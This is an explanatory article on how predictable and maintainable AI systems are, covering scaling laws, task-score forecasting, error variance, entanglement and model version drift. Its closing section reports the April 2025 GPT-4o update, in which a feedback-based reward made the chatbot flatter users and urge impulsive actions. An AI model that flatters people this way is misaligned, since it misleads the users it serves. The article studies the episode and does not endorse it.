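# Predictability and maintainability of AI systems as models and deployments grow

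## What it means for an AI system to be predictable and maintainable

An AI system is predictable to the extent that people can tell in advance how well and how safely it will work, and maintainable to the extent that they can correct, update or extend it without breaking what already worked. Both are harder than in ordinary software because developers train the central component, called the model, instead of writing it, and because the companies that run the largest models keep changing them while other businesses depend on them. The most widely used models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

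### How developers train and serve a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. For any run of tokens the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula, in which z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature:

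P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token comes up about 73% of the time, and at 0.5, about 88%. Lower temperatures make answers more repeatable, but some randomness remains at ordinary settings.

The scores depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which the developer sets by training. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After pre-training, the model can continue a text fluently but is an unreliable assistant. In the next stage, post-training, the developer uses sample answers, ratings of answers and other signals to shape how the model answers, follows instructions and refuses requests.

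A business can use a large model without running it. Its software sends text to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic serves a particular model, and receives the answer. The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the model behind that address. Each request includes a model name. Some names identify a snapshot, a dated version that the provider says it will not replace. Others are aliases, which the provider may point at a newer snapshot. Product names are even less specific, since one name can cover several versions. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models, lists versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025.

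Many people rely on the promise that a fixed model version will not change. Chauvin and colleagues mention developers who want no surprises in their products, researchers who want to repeat an experiment, and regulators who assess a model once and assume that the provider keeps serving it. They add that users have no practical way to check whether the model has changed.

Most applications also have a system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. Editing this prompt can change the model's behaviour considerably, even if the weights stay the same. Three times in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

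### A support assistant, layer by layer

For example, an online shop might have an assistant that answers customers' questions. A customer asks whether the shop will take back shoes worn once. The shop's software searches the help pages for the few passages that match best. It then joins the system prompt (use only these passages, never promise a refund), the passages, and the question, and sends the result to a hosted model's endpoint. The serving stack runs the model, and the customer reads the answer.

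| Layer | Who controls it | Can it change without the shop acting? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop | No |
| Document search and help pages | The shop | No, but a colleague may edit a help page without thinking of the assistant |
| Model, under a snapshot name | The provider | The provider says it will not |
| Model, under an alias | The provider | Yes, when the provider points the alias at a newer snapshot |
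| Serving stack | The provider | Yes |

The lower rows of the table cover many kinds of change. Providers may change chips or numerical code to gain speed, train a model further after someone finds a way round its safeguards, or quantize it (store its weights at lower precision) to save money. Chauvin and colleagues list all of these as changes that can alter a service's answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) contrasts this with an ordinary software library, where a new release has a version number and a team tests it before adopting it. With a hosted model, the provider can update the weights, safety policies or serving infrastructure while the endpoint stays the same. If the assistant starts to refuse questions that it used to answer, the shop can't easily tell which of these changes is responsible, or whether the difference is chance variation.

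The shop could regain most of that control by running an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes, on its own machines. It would then have to maintain the serving stack as well.

Some qualities belong only to the whole system. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, separate the machine-learning component (the trained model, the pipeline that feeds it data and any code that reformats its output) from the system that contains it. A model's developer can test the component alone, but cannot tell from that whether it will slow down other programs on the same machine. Similarly, a provider can measure how often its model answers test questions correctly, but only the shop can find out whether its search brings up the right help page.

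### What there is to predict

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators" of AI systems, which are measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. The scope ranges from one user's query to the state of the whole field several years ahead. A shop that uses AI to write new text for customers, for example, needs to know whether an answer will be correct and within policy, but doesn't need to predict its exact wording.

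An average score does not show when a system will fail. The paper imagines six self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. For one of them, success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger who knows the route can decide whether to get in. For two others, the successes and failures follow no simple pattern, so the passenger can use only the average to decide. Similarly, if a support assistant reliably fails on questions involving two orders, the shop can send those questions to its staff, but an assistant that fails just as often with no pattern is much harder to manage.

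The paper concludes that a more predictable system is preferable if all else is equal, which seems right. It also claims that predictability should take priority over performance. The six cars don't support this stronger claim, because the comparison sets their average performance equal. Whether to give up some accuracy for predictability depends on how much harm a surprise would do, and a wrong refund promise does less harm than a crash.

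For a language model, "predictable" can refer to at least three different things, and people often run them together.

Before training a model, a company would like to forecast its abilities from the planned number of weights, amount of text and computing power, because pre-training is extremely expensive. The company usually wants to predict performance on downstream tasks, the ones people care about, such as answering questions or writing code, rather than performance at predicting the next token. The shop has an indirect interest in these forecasts, since it may want to know whether next year's model will be able to read a photographed receipt.

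Before releasing a finished model, a developer can try to predict how it will behave in real use. The developer can't test it on every question customers will think of, so the prediction has to be based on a sample of tests. For example, the developer might estimate how often, over a month of conversations, a shop's assistant will promise a refund that the shop's policy forbids.

Predictability also depends on whether the system will keep behaving as it did when it was tested. A shop that tested its assistant in March may want to rely on the results in June. Even a perfect forecast of the model's abilities would not help if the provider had pointed the model alias to a different version in May.

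All of these concern what people could have known beforehand, which is different from being able to explain an event afterward. In the paper's example, a delivery robot fails to deliver its parcel. Engineers may work out exactly why it failed, even if they could not have predicted the failure.

### Maintainability, and why weights are not like source code

Software engineers have a settled vocabulary for maintainability. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 divides it into five parts, which *A Systematic Literature Review of Soft Computing Techniques for Software Maintainability Prediction* (2022) sets out:

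- modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the rest;
- reusability: a part can serve in more than one system;
- analysability: people can find the cause of a failure, or judge what a proposed change would affect;
- modifiability: people can make the change without introducing new faults;
- testability: people can set criteria for the system and check whether it meets them.

In practice, a system is maintainable if someone can find a fault, fix it and test the fix without breaking something else. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from an industrial working group, defines maintainability as the ability to extend or improve a system while it still meets the requirements that have not changed. This definition suits AI systems well. By this standard, maintenance has failed if a new model reads receipts very well but starts to promise refunds. Engineers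 call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work.

Suppose the shop's checkout page charges for delivery twice. A programmer searches the source code, finds the line that adds the second charge, deletes it and runs the tests. Now suppose the assistant tells customers that they can return worn shoes when they can't. The assistant's search may have picked the wrong passage, the help page may be out of date, or the system prompt may be ambiguous. These are all faults in code or plain text, so the shop can find and fix them much as the programmer did.

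If the passage is right and the prompt is clear but the answer is still wrong, the cause is somewhere in the weights, and there is no line to inspect or delete. The weights are a very long list of unlabeled numbers, and the same numbers contribute to answers on every other subject. The provider can train the model further on correct answers about returns, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that such fine-tuning typically alters all of a model's weights, and that training in one domain affects answers in others. This is poor modularity as the standard defines it.

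Trained models also have no specification to check their weights against. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) lists requirements and design specifications among the things these models lack. A programmer can compare code with a document that states what the code must do. Nobody has written such a document for every question a language model might receive, so the training examples have to stand in for it.

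Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure of how hard a program will be to maintain, is not useful for trained models. It counts the independent paths through the code, and code with more branches is expected to be harder to maintain. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) explains that a trained model has a single path, because it performs the same sequence of calculations on every input, so its score is the same whatever it has learned. This is no longer quite accurate for many newer models, which send each token through only part of their weights (Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion), but the number of paths would still be a poor guide to their behaviour. The paper also raises a more practical problem with planning repairs. A manager can ask a programmer how long a fix will take, but fixing a trained model includes retraining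 it, and with the technology of 2019 developers generally could not estimate in advance how long that would take.

Practitioners seem to give maintainability little attention when they test machine-learning models. Lewis and colleagues asked people at a government technology centre, a research institute and a large industrial company which properties they test, or should test, in these models. Of the 128 answers, about 19% concerned accuracy, two concerned maintainability and one concerned ease of retraining. The survey is weak evidence because it had only 22 respondents, all of them invited.

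### When the questions change and the system does not

A support assistant's overall accuracy can fall even when nothing is wrong in any layer of the system. In a hypothetical case, 80% of customers in March ask about deliveries, where the assistant is right 95% of the time, and 20% ask about refunds, where it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 70 = 90%. Then the shop sells a batch of faulty shoes, and in June half of all questions are about refunds. Overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, although the assistant would handle each question as before.

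The shop's dashboard would show exactly the same fall if customers had kept asking the same mix of questions as in March and accuracy on refunds had dropped from 70% to 32.5%. That would be a serious regression, and the shop would need to find what caused it, whereas if only the mix of questions had changed, it would need to improve a weak spot that was always there.

To tell whether the assistant has changed or only its users' questions have, the shop can ask it the same set of questions in March and June, several times each because its answers vary by chance. If the answers have shifted by more than chance would explain, the system has changed. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a service answers the same inputs. It differs from a shift in what users ask, though each can contribute to the other. As *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes, people who use a model for a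 long time adapt their requests to its past successes and failures. Customers who find that the assistant handles refunds well will bring it harder refund cases, which can make an improved assistant appear to have got worse.

### The present scale

How much these problems matter depends on a system's deployment footprint: its users, the requests they send, the products that other companies build on it, and the number of versions in service at once. OpenAI's footprint is among the largest. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users, a number that chief executive Sam Altman gave for ChatGPT specifically, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). An earlier OpenAI announcement put the traffic through its APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses, at more than 15 billion tokens a minute. These are the company's own figures.

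The top-ranked model also changes often. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index and tracks which model ranks highest. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held it in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and expects that a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several of the leads. The count covers all developers, so it does not measure how often one provider replaces its own model. A shop that always used the top-ranked model during that period would have rebuilt its assistant 17 times. Each rebuild would have risked negative flips, which are questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

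## Whether a larger model can be predicted from smaller ones

Developers can forecast fairly well how good a larger language model will be at predicting the next token. They are much worse at forecasting its scores on downstream tasks, and researchers have only begun to measure whether larger models make more consistent mistakes.

### A formula for the loss

Pre-training works by lowering a number called the loss. To compute it, a developer runs text through the model, records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the natural logarithms of these probabilities and drops the minus sign. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

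A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or computing power. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of weights, which researchers call parameters when they count them.
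- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word.
- A and a set how much loss a limited model size adds, and how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows.
- B and b do the same for a limited amount of text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The team also trained a large model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For that model the formula gives:

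L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10^9)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct next token. Most of the loss is the constant E, which more parameters or text would not reduce. The predicted loss falls only to 1.89 with ten times as many parameters and the same text, and to 1.86 with ten times as much text and the same number of parameters.

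Chinchilla tested the method. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and took the same amount of computing power to train as Chinchilla, but used about a quarter as much text. The fitted laws implied that Gopher was much too large for its computing budget and that a smaller model trained on more text would do better. Assuming Gopher was trained on about 300 billion tokens, the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. Hoffmann and colleagues advise some caution about that comparison because Chinchilla, with four times as much training text, is more likely to have already seen some of the test material. But Chinchilla also did better on most question-answering tests, where they considered this less of a concern.

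### How far the formula holds

The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. Without the original data, they recovered 240 training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and computing power from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. They found that the printed exponents were rounded, and that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical training set. They also found that the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values, which the original team confirmed.

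| Constants | E | A | a | B | b | Loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 |
| Before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 |

All three versions give losses for Chinchilla within 0.05 of each other, but that spread is about as large as the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. The versions also lead to different plans. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original fit implies that a developer with Chinchilla's budget should use about 70 tokens of text per parameter, whereas the refit implies about 20, the ratio Chinchilla's developers used.

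The original paper also reported an extremely narrow margin of error for its estimate of how the best model size grows with the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a margin this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, while the original team probably had fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the published figures again and found a margin more than forty times wider. The original paper's main advice, that developers should increase parameters and text in equal proportion, still held.

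A formula can also fit existing models closely and still forecast larger ones badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits well when it is given all of the Chinchilla data, including the largest runs. The researchers then fitted it only to runs that used less computing power and predicted the runs that used more, with a fifty-fold gap between the two groups. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had warned that they had only two comparable large-scale runs, and that their results curved slightly away from the assumed law at high compute budgets.

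So a larger model's loss can be predicted from smaller models when the gap in scale is moderate, though the error grows with the gap. The forecast covers only pre-training, and post-training then changes the model's behaviour, with side effects.

### Why a smooth loss can give a sudden jump in scores

Suppose the shop's assistant has to give customers the returns address, which is 30 tokens long. A single wrong token, such as a wrong house number, makes the address useless. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole address is right with probability p^30.

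| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole address is right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 74% |

The first column improves steadily, while the second stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. A developer who tested the weakest of these models on 200 addresses would probably see no correct answers, and could easily conclude that models of this kind can't do the task.

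Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in a similar way. If the score counts only the model's top choice, a model can give the right option more and more probability without gaining a point until that option becomes its top choice.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes tasks on which models below a certain size do no better than chance while larger ones succeed. These abilities are hard to forecast from the smaller models, whose scores stay flat and give no sign of the later rise.

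Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates the jump. In the returns address example, if the developer counts correct tokens instead of correct addresses, the four models score 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and the improvement looks gradual.

Later work only partly supports this reply. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) agree in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that a different metric sometimes removes the jump, but they also cite work by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) in which other breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent".

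Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the practical difficulty remains. A customer can't send shoes to an address that is 95% correct, so the shop has to care about the metric that jumps, which is the share of answers that are fully correct. Their argument does offer a better way to forecast it. A developer can measure the per-token probability in small models, extrapolate it, and then calculate the chance of a fully correct answer.

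This calculation is very sensitive to small errors, though. If the developer forecasts a per-token probability of 0.97 and the actual probability is 0.98, the forecast for the whole address is 40% but the actual figure is 55%. The method also assumes that mistakes are independent, but a model that gets the street wrong may well get the postcode wrong too.

### Scaling curves on 46 tasks

Researchers often forecast a larger model's task scores in two steps. They first predict its loss, then predict the scores from that loss. Some evidence supports the second step. Models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to get similar scores, and several teams have reported that scores are a linear function of a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential.

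Lourie and colleagues checked how often that straight line appears. They took the published results of Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had trained models of several sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks, and they classified the curve for each task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- inverse scaling, where scores get worse as the models get better at predicting text;
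- nonmonotonic scaling, where scores change direction along the way;
- noisy scaling, where scores improve but scatter widely around the trend;
- trendless scaling, where no pattern is visible;
- breakthrough scaling, where scores stay low and then rise steeply.

Inverse and nonmonotonic scaling are arguably worse for a forecaster than a breakthrough. Before a breakthrough, small models show little sign of the coming improvement, but when scores reverse direction with scale, the trend in small models is misleading. A developer might drop a task because scores fall at first, even though a larger model would have handled it well, or might see early gains and promise customers an improvement that never arrives.

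The tasks came from established tests such as BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

The result also depended on the validation data, the text researchers use to measure the loss. To compare models trained on different text, they have to use the same validation data for every model. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on program code in 100 languages, the C4 models appeared to score much better for the same loss. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on the code.

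A likely reason is that a model can be poor at predicting code and still be good at answering questions in English, so its score looks surprisingly high for its loss on code. Whatever the cause, a developer who used such curves to choose between two sets of training text could reach the opposite decision by measuring loss on different text.

Next, Lourie and colleagues compared the Gadre results with a second project, by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), which shared ten tasks with the first. Three examples show how far the curves could differ:

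- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the first project and followed a clean line in the second. The two projects had given the models different numbers of answer choices.
- On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, both trends were positive, but their shape and the amount of noise differed greatly.
- On BoolQ, the second project showed no trend, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

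The problems can be as mundane as a wrong answer key. The software behind the first project had contained one for SIQA, another of the ten shared tasks, so Lourie and colleagues left that test out of their analysis.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks, one set of models and one way of plotting the results, so it is not an estimate for tasks in general. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects might share undetected biases and that their finding concerns current practice. Better ways of measuring and fitting could make more of the tasks predictable. Still, forecasters cannot assume that a task will scale smoothly and have to check each one.

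### Steady averages and surprising tasks

Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than single tasks, partly because a jump on one task has little effect on the average. If an index gives equal weight to 50 benchmarks and one of them jumps by 40 points, the index rises by less than one point. Epoch AI's capabilities index should therefore move more steadily than most of the tests in it.

A higher average score can hide losses on particular tasks, which matters to a business that relies on one of them. On MMLU, Chinchilla's average accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 subjects and equally well on two, but worse on college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, the average rose from 54.4% to 65.1%, but Chinchilla did worse on four of them. Chance may account for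 some of these losses, and the two models also differed in details of their training.

The size of the gain is also hard to predict from the loss. The formula gives a difference in loss of about 0.05 between the two models, but no way to convert that difference into the 7.6-point gain on MMLU.

### Newer forecasting methods

Three papers from 2026 try to improve on this, each by changing the question a little.

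Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, ask whether very small models are useful for forecasting. Earlier researchers had found them unreliable. In a well-known case, a 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated that model size and text should each grow roughly 3.2 times. Developers who followed the older advice trained large models on too little text. Later studies traced much of the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and how to tune the training settings.

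The new paper attributes most of the problem to tuning. Before training, a developer has to choose settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. The team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying many combinations of settings at each size. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

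This is encouraging for laboratories with little money, because the smallest of these models train in under an hour on one graphics processor. However, the largest test model had 268 million parameters, which is about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit but less than a two-hundredth the size of Chinchilla. *Small-Scale Experiments* warns that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and recommends small models mainly for learning which designs improve with size. The paper also forecasts loss, not task scores. To connect the two, it relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same text have the same abilities when they have the same loss.

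Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how well the best models, rather than typical ones, score for a given amount of pre-training computation. Their estimate is the score that 98% of finished models do not exceed. They used about 5,000 existing test results and 2,000 new ones, covering six benchmarks and models released between 2022 and 2026. At 10^24 arithmetic operations, about 1.7 times what Chinchilla used, they estimate that a model with good post-training can reach 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

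To check whether such limits last, the team fitted them to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so a limit fitted to older models underestimated what newer models could do with the same computing power.

A shortfall of two points means that 4% of models exceed the limit, twice the intended 2%. The fitted curve had an average error of 2.2 points, against 3.6 for a crude baseline that ignored computing power. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that the limits on several tasks hold from one period to the next. But they deliberately tested only within the range of computing power they had already seen, so this check does not show that the limits can be extended to larger models.

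They also found that models that had only been pre-trained quite often scored lower than models trained with less compute, while the upper limit on scores after post-training rose much more consistently. A developer can therefore forecast what a compute budget makes possible more reliably than how a particular model will perform, but the shop needs the second forecast because it has to use a particular model.

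In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace simple formulas with a small neural network, trained on the records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks at successive points. The network forecasts a model's later scores from its scores so far and the probabilities that the model currently gives to 256,000 individual tokens. The individual probabilities matter because two models with the same average loss can have quite different strengths and weaknesses.

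The network's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average for runs that were not in its training data. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. The network also produced ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and they did so 77.6% of the time. When comparing two training set-ups, it correctly predicted which would end up better in 76.6% of cases.

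Prediction error varied a lot by task, averaging about half a point on HellaSwag and 5.3 points on BoolQ. On BoolQ, guessing the average of past scores was off by 7.0 points.

The main restriction is that the network needs data from the first 20% of a run to forecast the remaining 80%. The forecast can help a developer decide whether to stop a run that is going badly, but by then the developer has spent a fifth of the money. Before training starts, the network can't predict what a large model will be able to do, which was the original question. None of the three methods forecasts how often a finished model will misbehave, and measuring that requires testing the model itself.

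### Whether larger models make more consistent mistakes

As in the self-driving car example, errors that follow a pattern are easier to work around than errors that don't. One simple pattern is repetition. A model asked the same question repeatedly may make the same mistake every time or only occasionally.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how this balance changes with the size of the model and the length of the task. They asked models each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

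error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, the distance between its average answer and the right one. Variance is the random part, the scatter of its answers around that average. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance as a share of total error.

Programming tasks give the simplest example, because each automatic test of the model's code either passes or fails. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in 3 of 30 attempts. The error is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, so 10% of the error is random. A better model passes in 27 of 30 attempts. Its error is 0.1, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is again 0.09, so 90% of the error is random. The second model is far more reliable, though its results vary just as much as the first model's. A model can therefore have a high random share because it now usually succeeds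 at something it used to fail at, not because it is erratic.

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about the model's own attitudes to safety. In one case, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

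The clearest result was that the random share of the models' error was larger on questions where they wrote out longer reasoning before answering. Since harder questions also take longer, the team compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had a clearly higher random share than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. In programming, attempts with more actions also had a higher random share.

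The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, the share of those errors that were random fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

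Hägele and colleagues also trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their systematic error fell faster than their random error. This experiment is the cleanest of the set, but its models are very different from a commercial chatbot.

The paper drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM argued that the abstract emphasised the wrong results, because the random share stayed level or fell in most of the experiments on model size. He also objected that the measure rates a model as highly "incoherent" if its variance is tiny and its bias even tinier, although such a model hardly ever fails. He thought the results gave almost no evidence about whether a far more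 capable system would consistently pursue a harmful goal.

In replies under the post, members of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing, especially in an accompanying blog post, overstated the implications. They maintained that greater ability did not consistently make errors less random, and that the effect of length was very robust. According to the current abstract, the effect of size depends on the experiment, which matches the data better than a general claim in either direction.

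Another LessWrong post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the result about length. It suggests that for many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long argument can support several. Long attempts would then scatter more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The comparison within each question does not rule this out. The correlation still matters to someone running a long task, but it doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes the scatter.

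*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the random part mixes at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy. If that is right, an engineer can't work out what to fix from a single percentage.

Asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers reduces random errors in general. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it. The systematic error stayed the same. The shop could use this method for a question about the returns period, at several times the cost per answer. It would not help with an assistant that can issue refunds itself, because the first attempt would already have sent the money.

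## Why changing one behaviour alters others

Training a model to do one thing better often changes its other behaviour, because the same weights produce both. Engineers call this entanglement, and they saw it in machine-learning systems years before ChatGPT.

### A model with two inputs

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), which draws on experience with such systems at Google, sums up entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model with only two inputs is enough to show this.

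Suppose the online shop predicts how many days a parcel will take by combining its own estimate with the courier's. Both estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 days, and their errors are independent. Training looks for the combination with the smallest error, which here means weighting each estimate by one over the square of its typical error. Each gets a weight of 0.5. Then the shop improves its own estimate, so that its typical error falls to 1 day, and trains the model again:

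weight of the shop's estimate = (1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.8

weight of the courier's estimate = (1/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.2

The courier's estimate has not changed, but it now counts for less than half as much as before. The typical error of the combined prediction falls from 1.4 days to 0.9, but predictions can still get worse for some customers. Suppose the shop's estimate doesn't account for ferries and is always 3 days short for customers on islands, while the courier's estimate is right for them. The combined prediction for these customers used to be 1.5 days short and is now 2.4 days short. If few customers live on islands, this regression barely affects the overall error, and the update looks like a success.

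Sculley and colleagues apply the principle to training settings and the choice of training data as well as to inputs. They also warn that correcting an input can do damage. If the courier's estimates have always been a day too long, training will have compensated, and the shop's predictions will become too short as soon as the courier fixes the fault.

Other teams can also come to depend on a model without telling its owners. The shop's warehouse staff might count how often the assistant labels a complaint "faulty item" and use the count to decide which stock to inspect. A new version that labels the same complaints "damaged" would make the count wrong, even if it gave customers better answers.

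One remedy in the paper is to use a separate model for each problem. This works less well when the system combines the models' answers, because improving one model can make the combined result worse if that model's remaining errors become more like those of the others. The paper reports engineering experience, not experiments, so it does not show how often any of this happens.

### One set of weights for every task

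A language model has the same problem on a much larger scale, and the way training adjusts the shared weights shows why.

For each training example, the training software computes a gradient, a list of how much the loss on that example would rise if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. If the example comes from task A, the loss on some other task B changes by about

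−η (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the size of the step, g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two tasks, and the dot means multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the products. Training on A also improves B if the sum is positive and makes B worse if it is negative. B stays the same only if the products happen to cancel out. A developer can calculate this effect only for tasks that have a test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

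In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A few days later, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the company had wanted a more intuitive default personality and had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a more complicated cause.

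OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to its training separately, then combines them into one updated model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developer's software scores them by combining several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

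Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

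| Weight of the thumbs signal | Total for the candid answer | Total for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If two changes each raise the weight of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by ten points, training still favours candour over flattery when either change is tested alone, but it favours flattery when both are in place.

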